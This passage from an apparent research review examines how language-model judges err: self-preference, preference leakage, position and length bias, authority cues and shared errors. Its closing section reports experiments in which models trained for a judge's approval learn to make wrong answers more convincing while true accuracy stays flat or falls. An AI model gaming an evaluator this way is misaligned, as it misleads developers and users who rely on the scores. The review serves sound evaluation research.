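Most of the reduction in bias came from combining the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Mixing the tests in equal shares brought it down to 0.022, and weighting them brought it to 0.014. Although wrong labels were the largest source of the bias, label calibration raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini.

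Mixing questions from several models dilutes each model's advantage on its own questions. When seven models contribute equally, each has that advantage on a seventh of the questions and is at a disadvantage on the rest. But the wrong answer keys stay in the test, and good models still lose marks because of them. If most of the generators agree on a wrong answer, none of the four steps is likely to expose it. The procedure also uses about 30% more tokens.

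### When the same model also marks the answers

Translation has no single right answer, so a wrong key can't explain an advantage there. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, nevertheless found one. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts for every translation direction they studied. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written it scored the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers turned the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo:

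| Translator | Gemini writes and judges | GPT-4.1 writes and judges | Claude writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranks itself first. The only exception to self-bias in the individual languages was Gemini on Kurdish, where it ranked itself almost the same as its rivals ranked it.

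Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two. For Gemini this is 1.22 − 1.48, or −0.26, and a negative number means that the model favours itself. The calculation treats the other two models' rankings as correct and doesn't use rankings by human translators. If both models rank Gemini too low, a fair ranking of its own work will look like bias. Each of them also ranks itself first, which pushes Gemini down. Part of the self-bias measured in one model may therefore come from the self-bias of the other two.

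The researchers then studied test writing and judging separately. To study test writing, they used MetricX-QE, a separate model built to rate translations, to do the scoring. To study judging, they had the three models judge translations of texts written by people.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
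| Writes and judges | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

They conclude that the two biases compound, since every model favoured itself more when it both wrote the test and judged the answers than when it only wrote the test. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced a larger bias than doing both. The comparison is loose because the judging-only figures come from different texts, but only Claude's results clearly show the two biases compounding.

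They suggest that the bias in test writing comes from a lack of variety. In languages that a model knows poorly, it relies on a narrow set of phrases, which it then handles better than other models do. In one of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, a single word repeats dozens of times, and Gemini's own translation replaced the whole string with "various other activities". Such breakdowns affected 22.3% of Gemini's texts, 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's, which fits Claude's small bias as a test writer. However, Gemini rarely repaired its own broken texts. It left the repetition in about 90% of its translations from Aymara, compared with 94% for the other two models.

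Filtering for diversity reduced self-bias somewhat. The researchers kept the 50 of each model's 200 texts that least resembled its others. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, Gemini's self-bias went from −0.21 on a random selection to −0.17, GPT-4.1's from −0.24 to −0.20, and Claude's from −0.05 to slightly above zero. When the models also judged, filtering barely changed Claude's self-bias, from −0.62 to −0.60, and did not improve GPT-4.1's.

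Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara. The three models also ranked three weaker open-weight models in the same order, so a strong model can still be useful for comparing models well below its own level. The risk of self-bias is greatest when a model ranks itself against close competitors.

### Whether judges recognise their own work

Judges favour their own answers on human-written questions too, and early research examined self-recognition as a possible cause. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When two of these models compared their summaries, their preferences for their own added up to more than 100%, so they could not both be right. GPT-4 also picked out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time,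 compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles was enough to raise both models' accuracy above 90%, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. In a further test, they told the judges which model had written each summary, sometimes falsely. On one of two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary was labelled as their own. On the other, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

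### Whether a judge's own answers are simply better

A model that writes the best answers should prefer them. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives others' answers, without a separate measure of quality, can find bias where there is none. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer. If the judge gives its answer 8 and the gold score is 7, only the extra point counts as self-preference. Some judges underrate their own answers. On a set of difficult user requests, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own answers from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

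Tasks with checkable answers give a cleaner test. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models compare their own answers in maths, factual knowledge and coding with those of seven others, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, preferred its own maths answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

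These two figures are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it always picks its own answer in those. In the other four, it picks its own answer three or four times. It has then picked its own answer about 99 times and been right to do so in 96, even though it almost never picks the other answer when its own is wrong.

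The 86% still doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that could not solve a problem may fail to spot a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If, for example, a judge votes for its own mistake 50% of the time and for the other model's 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference is self-preference.

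Rerunning four earlier studies with this control left only 10.4% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. GPT-4's preference for its own news summaries, the main result of the 2024 work, reversed. GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own summary when it was the worse of the two than to choose another model's summary in the same position. GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, so this result depends on a model's judgement, but the results in maths and coding do not.

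Some of the larger models still showed a real bias towards their own answers. On factual questions it had got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer an average probability of 62%, compared with 43% for another model's wrong answer. There were only 50 such questions, and Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 or earlier.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied newer judges, which gave a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time. In coding, the criteria were tests that a program could run, so each verdict could be checked objectively. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when the code came from an unrelated model. For most other judges, this ratio was between 1 and 2, and a few showed no self-preference.

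GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A ratio of 20 can arise when a judge hardly ever passes other models' failures, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 approved most of its own failures. GPT-5's mistakes may also be harder to spot than other models'. On tests that both GPT-5 and one comparison model had failed, the ratio was about 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 against Qwen 3 235B. Both ratios are well below 20 but far too large for difficult questions alone to explain. On simple instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with a margin of error that included no bias.

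To study judgements that a program can't check, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, and took the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for how strict GPT-5 is in general, they found that it scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100. An error of that size could change the ranking of two closely matched models, but here it would only have widened GPT-5's lead, which was already 8 points by the majority verdict.

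The studies disagree on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges much less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed effects once they applied their control, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning made judges slightly more accurate but no less biased towards their own answers. Reasoning probably helps a judge catch more mistakes in all answers, including its own, without closing the gap between how often it catches its own mistakes and how often it catches others'. A majority vote of five judges helped more with GPT-5's code, cutting the ratio from 20 to about 4.

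### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often train a small "student" model on a stronger model's answers, then use the stronger model to judge the student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the teachers as judges.

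Suppose GPT-4o judges that its student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini judges that GPT-4o's student wins only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is a fifth, or 20%, above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is 60%, which is also 20% above average. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, so it is 20%. In the experiment, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the student model and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B.

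For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so this could mean that neither favoured its student or that both preferred the same style.

The effect was about as strong for a student's student, at 19% to 22%, but it weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. It dropped to 8.9% when a close relative of the teacher judged, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with older relatives. The score was only 5.2% when the small models learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers instead of the teachers' own answers. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the leakage in proportion, but there was no threshold below which it vanished.

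Self-recognition can't easily explain this, because the judges did no better than chance at identifying their students' answers. A small classifier trained for the purpose, however, could tell which of the three students had written a response 82% of the time. A judge can evidently respond to a familiar way of writing without being able to identify whose it is. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had almost the same effect.

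Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on answers by models trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4's rate of mistakes in favour of these models was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of mistakes against them. Neither telling it to avoid the bias nor paraphrasing the answers helped, but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Testers can take such precautions only if they know or suspect that the judge is related to the model it is judging, and most developers do not disclose their training data.

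## How and how often judge models get verdicts wrong

A judge can misjudge answers even from models unrelated to it, because of chance, the order or style of the answers, or a problem that the judge can't solve. The broadest recent evidence comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, ranging from 2024 models such as GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Three benchmarks supplied the pairs of answers that the judges compared. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as maths and coding, labelled by which answer is correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. The table shows seven of the judges. A judge that always repeats its verdict has a test-retest reliability of 1, and one that favours neither position has a position bias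 of 0.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.916 | 0.094 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |
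| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |

Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted the step-by-step reasoning that newer models do before answering, to keep the judges comparable. The figures for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 may therefore understate what these models can do in normal use.

### The gap between agreement and kappa

In the study's main result, raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but part of it may come from the ties mentioned in the first section, since kappa seems to include them and the agreement figure does not.

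Their other results make it possible to check this. When there are two labels and both are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, so

κ = (p_o − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p_o − 1

and the gap between agreement and kappa is 1 − p_o. In the chemistry test, for example, the gap was 15 points. These are the averages for all 21 judges, in points:

| Benchmark | Human ties | Gap expected from chance | Reported gap |
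|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Yes | 17 | 39 |
| JudgeBench | No | 21 | 24 |
| RewardBench | No | 9 | 10 |

The formula is nearly right on the two benchmarks without ties but off by 22 points on MT-Bench, which has them, so ties probably account for more than half of the headline gap. If chance agreement with three labels is about one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties.

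Judge models and people mostly agree on which of two answers is better, but often disagree on whether the answers differ in quality. This is a weakness when a team wants to know whether a new model improves on the old one, but it is different from the weakness in the headline.

Uneven labels raise chance agreement, as the chemistry test showed, although Norman and colleagues write that balanced labels do. *VADE* (2026), which builds finance and law tasks for AI agents, compares a judge with human reviewers on 632 marking criteria. The judge and reviewers agreed on 96.7%, but kappa was only 0.77 because both passed more than nine in ten. With balanced labels, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.93.

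### Random variation between runs

Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 1, a judge can reach different verdicts on the same two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs of answers from each of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair.

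Most of the variation came from a minority of the pairs. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 pairs, but on another 8, more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. The pairs were deliberately close, and both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so position bias may explain some of the changes in verdict. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

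At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Rounding may explain why they did not reach zero. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and on a shared server the order can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time. When two verdicts are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks. Ayyagari (2026) considers this a likely cause in *Pinned and Still Unstable* but did not test it.

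Ayyagari measured how much verdicts still vary at temperature 0. Four judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed reference model ten times, always in the same order. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of the comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard, it was only 0.13%, but the cloud service may have returned some stored verdicts instead of computing new ones, which would make any of the judges look more consistent than they are.

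The two studies define a flip differently. If a judge compares the same two answers 10 times and prefers the first in 8 runs, Yagubyan's flip rate is 20%, the share of runs outside the majority. Ayyagari's is 36%, the share of pairs of runs that disagree (16 of 45). The gap between 13.6% at temperature 1 and about 5% at temperature 0 would be wider if both studies used the same definition.

Random changes in verdict partly cancel out over hundreds of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on roughly one comparison in eight, yet in all ten runs it ranked the same model first and put the same models in its top three and top five. The Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five contained different models in about half of all pairs of runs.

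Changing the judge affected the results more than repeating the test. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, mostly based on rankings by their makers or public leaderboards. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 12 of the 15 came out as expected in every run, but only 8 did with every judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of all model pairs in opposite orders, though answers cut off by a length limit may have contributed to that.

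Many of these rankings would be uncertain even if the judge always gave the same verdict on the same answer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari could not reliably tell which model was better in 4 to 6 of the 9 pairs of models ranked next to each other, mainly because there were too few questions.

### Position bias

A pairwise prompt has to put one answer first, and when a judge would otherwise rate the answers about equally, their order can decide the verdict. Running the same test again doesn't remove this position bias, because the bias pushes the verdicts the same way every time.

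Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the first position was from one half:

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

Bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. Newer models were not always less biased. GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) were more biased than the older GPT-4o.

The largest bias figures may be about double the true values. A judge that keeps its verdict when the answers swap places picks each position once, so only pairs on which it changes its verdict can add to the bias. By the formula above, Qwen 3 8B would have to change its verdict on at least 38% of pairs to reach a bias of 0.192, but in a separate set of runs on MT-Bench it did so on 19%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have to change its verdict on at least 25% of pairs, but did so on 12%. The order of the judges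 is probably right, but Qwen may choose its favoured position closer to 60% of the time than 69%.

Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its bias score is low, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, had a bias of only 0.004 but changed its verdict on 9.5% of the swapped pairs. Some of those changes will have been random, since its test-retest reliability was 0.917.

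The order of the answers matters more when the problems are hard for the judge. Among the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for order effects, the average share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini's share rose from 13% to 38%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges with the highest kappa on JudgeBench, the share fell from about 4% to 2%. This fits the idea that order influences a judge more when it has no better reason to choose.

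Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 72% of the questions. But "Response A" in that study can mean either the first answer or the one GPT-4o mini wrote, so the result could equally be self-preference.

### Length and formatting

Early judges had a reputation for rewarding long answers, and AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks models by a judge's verdicts, added a correction for length in 2024. Norman and colleagues now find that length has almost no effect. The correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested. They contrast this with work from around 2023 that attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to such effects.

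The two figures are on different scales, but the drop is very large on either one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, so a correlation of 0.011 explains about 0.01%, and shares of 20% to 40% correspond to correlations of about 0.45 to 0.63.

The near-zero correlation between answer length and verdict for all 21 judges raises doubt about the measurement. Stronger models tend to write fuller answers, and MT-Bench includes some very weak models, so even a judge that scored only on quality should show some correlation. The biases may cancel out, or the calculation may have mixed up the two orders in which each pair appeared. A better test would lengthen an answer without improving it and check whether the score rises.

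Ayyagari's results suggest that length still affects verdicts. Every judge reversed two of the 15 expected orderings, and the length of the answers could explain one of those reversals. The judges disagreed about the winner in a third ordering, but one of two adjustments for length removed the disagreement. Length bias has probably shrunk since 2023, but the figure of 0.011 is too low to take at face value.

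The best recent evidence on the effect of formatting is indirect. In work on preference leakage, removing the formatting from answers cut a judge's preference for models trained on its outputs by almost half. Norman and colleagues did not test formatting.

### Authority and other cues

A citation, a well-known name or a claim that other readers liked an answer can change a judge's score even when the answer is no better. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven such cues with seven judges and 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. They put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of some answers, and to others they added a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful or that 87% had found it unhelpful. To test appeals to authority, they had a language model insert a plausible academic citation. Negative cues lowered scores more than positive cues raised them.

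The name and reviewer cues don't change the answer itself, so any change in score is bias. The citation test is harder to interpret because a judge can't easily check whether the cited work exists, and lowering the score is reasonable if the citation looks invented.

Xu and colleagues also examined what happens inside the judge, using three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers recorded the activations for an answer with and without a cue, and selected the cases in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points. From the differences they calculated a direction v for each type of cue. They could then push the judge along that direction while it worked:

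h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at one layer and α sets the strength and sign of the push. A push forwards made the judge score an unaltered answer as though it carried the cue, and a push backwards returned an answer with the cue to its original score. Random pushes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model alone does not explain the result.

The same directions helped predict which scores a cue would lower. On three benchmarks not used to fit the predictor, its AUC was 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a predictor that used only the text. AUC is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

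The directions come only from cases with a large change in score, so they describe a swayed judge's internal state but don't measure how often judges are swayed. Xu and colleagues also don't claim to have found how a cue normally sways a judge. The method requires access to the judge's activations, so it can't be used on judges that are available only through a company's interface.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

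Judging an answer is easier than producing one when the judge can check it without solving the problem again. For example, a judge can substitute a proposed solution into an equation, or reject a long derivation after finding one wrong step. Choosing between two answers is even easier, because the judge only needs to rule one out.

Other answers have no such shortcut. A judge that doesn't know the boiling point of ethanol can't tell whether 78 °C or 87 °C is right. Finding a missing case in a proof can take as much insight as writing the proof. The working can even mislead a judge, which may adopt the mistakes in a fluent but wrong solution, as GPT-4 did on the maths questions in the MT-Bench study.

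Each pair in JudgeBench has a correct choice, so random guessing would agree with the label half the time. The 21 judges' agreement with the labels ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B, not far above chance, to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, a spread more than four times as wide as on MT-Bench.

A good result on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a judge can mark difficult problems. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. From GPT-4o through GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench. MT-Bench compares verdicts with people's preferences on tasks such as travel blogs and rewrites, and those preferences are noisy enough to hide a large improvement in a judge's ability to recognise a correct answer.

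Judges that rely on their own knowledge can also mark far too many answers correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which a program could mark. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. But one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers correct and only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, inflating both scores and reversing the order of the two models.

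Written questions are usually harder than multiple-choice ones because there are no options to eliminate, so these numbers probably underestimate the true inflation.

### What a reference answer changes

A judge given a correct answer doesn't have to solve the problem, only decide whether another answer matches. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures the difference this makes on 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

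| What the judge had | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor background knowledge | 0.645 | 0.29 |
| Background knowledge | 0.852 | 0.70 |
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 0.84 |

By the rule from the first section, a true gap of 10 points between two models would shrink to about 3 points with the first judge and about 8 with the last, if each judge's error rates are the same for both models. Part of the last judge's advantage arises because the correct answers in this test repeated the reference, which made them very easy to accept. Answers that express the same idea in different words would be a harder test.

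A reference can also mislead the judge. When a judge looking for errors in 310 summaries was given a reference summary, it flagged slightly more sentences that were correct but absent from the reference. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. It arises because a document has many acceptable summaries and the reference is just one of them. The Hawaii blog post task from MT-Bench would pose the same problem, since it also has many acceptable answers.

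The benefit also depends on who writes the reference. Writing its own reference helped GPT-4 judge maths answers, but a judge's own reference can't supply knowledge the judge lacks. For the hardest questions, the reference has to come from a person, a program or a more capable model.

Judge models don't always follow the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaces correct references with false ones and finds that judges often grade by their own answer to the question instead. The paper treats this as a failure because the judge's task is to compare an answer with the reference. A judge that ignores a false reference may still reach the factually correct verdict, but the same tendency could lead it to overrule a correct reference when its own answer is wrong. Neither the verdict nor the final score shows which of the two happened.

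Even a judge with good references can misjudge an answer that has to meet many criteria. The judge in *VADE* received a reference analysis and the relevant evidence, and agreed with the reviewers on 96.7% of individual criteria. But an answer passed only if it met every criterion, so one disagreement could reverse the verdict, and agreement on whole answers fell to 81.7%. That figure is based on only 60 answers, so the true rate could be roughly 70% to 90%.

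### Shared errors

When a judge has no reference answers, its mistakes do the most damage if the model it grades makes the same ones. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those (60%), the model's reported score is 55 + 9 = 64 instead of 60.

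If the two models had agreed on only a third of those 15 questions, the model would have scored 60, its true accuracy. A stronger model might get 90 right, including 75 that the judge also gets right. It loses 15 marks on the questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Both are wrong on 5 questions, and if they agree on 3 of those, the stronger model scores only 78.

The 60% in this example comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used stored answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Counting only these questions matters because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

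| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The baseline is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were built on the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

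A baseline that assumes models choose among wrong options at random is easy to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Faulty answer keys can also make agreement look like shared error, because two models that both give the right answer are marked as making the same mistake. This affects the best models most. If 6.5% of a test's keys are wrong, up to half of the apparent errors of a model that misses 13% of the test could come from the key. Faulty keys may explain some of the rise in shared errors among accurate models, but they could not explain why nearly every pair of models exceeded the baseline.

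Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge, treating its own answers as the answer key. As in the example above, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was greatest for models from the judge's own company. A judge that reads the whole response can do better, because it may recognise a good argument for an answer it would not have given.

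Goel and colleagues studied judges that did read the responses. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply rise with accuracy, so they adapted kappa:

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that two models pick the same option if each chooses at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement, c_exp, is that probability for two unrelated models with the same average confidence in the correct answer. If both models put 80% on the correct option of a four-option question and spread the rest evenly, their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.76, κ_p is (0.76 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.31. A κ_p of zero means that the models are no more alike than expected from their accuracy.

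All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, as measured by κ_p, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of the difference in scores was deserved, since the models most similar to a good judge also tended to be more accurate. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and were generally weaker for the larger judges. A judge from another company therefore avoids direct self-preference but can still favour models similar to it.

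Better models may not reduce the problem. Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 open-weight models and found that more capable models from different developers were more similar to each other. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and faulty answer keys could exaggerate this trend too.

Newer judges still share errors on open-ended work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three language models with Jev, a cheaper type of model that marks answers against written criteria. Jev gave the wrong verdict on 92 items from HealthBench, the set of medical conversations. The language models made the same mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts on those items, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

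Agreement was even stronger on Jev's high-confidence mistakes. On 82 of 84 such items, drawn from several datasets, the median verdict of the three language models matched Jev's wrong answer. Adding Jev as a fourth judge never significantly improved the panel's accuracy.

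## What happens when answers are selected or trained to please a judge

Most of the error rates above come from judges marking ordinary answers, not ones selected or trained to win the judge's approval. Developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward in training. Both uses favour answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones, so the judge's error rate on the resulting answers is higher than the rate measured beforehand.

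Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Training the model against this judge then makes its wrong answers more persuasive, and the judge accepts 60% of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 36 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 60 | 36 of 60 |
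| Reported score | 54% | 72% |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 67% | 50% |
| True accuracy | 40% | 40% |

The reported score rises by 18 points, although the model still gets 40 questions right. Human labels collected before training would not reveal the problem, because at the old error rates a reported score of 72% implies a true accuracy of (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 70%.

### Training against a judge's verdicts

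Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced this effect with Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, on grade-school maths problems. The model answered each training problem four times and marked its own answers without an answer key. When it accepted one answer and rejected another, training pushed it towards the accepted one. Zhou also checked the model's final answers on 1,319 separate problems against the correct numbers. This check was not used in training.

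Training for the judge's approval raised the share of test answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers after training, up from 65%. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between judged and true accuracy hardly changed, so the wider gap came from rewarding the judge's approval.

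The size of the gap follows from the judge's error rates:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Here a is the true accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m is the share of correct answers it rejects. In the example above, the gap after training is 0.60 × 0.60 − 0.40 × 0.10, or 0.32. Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, which is 0.60 in the example.

Zhou had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, which made the largest possible gap 79 points. The actual gap reached 73.5. In a test with reasoning switched on, the model was right 84% of the time, and the gap was only 9 points out of a possible 16. The largest gap therefore comes from an artificially weakened model, though any model working at the edge of its ability leaves similar room for inflation.

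The bound follows only from the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't predict how much training will raise the rate. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three training runs and did not rise in the other two.

Judges that had no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 57% of Qwen's wrong answers, up from 48%, and the larger Qwen 3 14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. Even a panel of three judges from different companies, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, let through 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%. Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges. As with the shared errors described earlier, a panel helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

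Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar experiment with a different training method and a wider range of judges. Wang first set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose true accuracy was 33% at the start:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | True accuracy after 150 steps |
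|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
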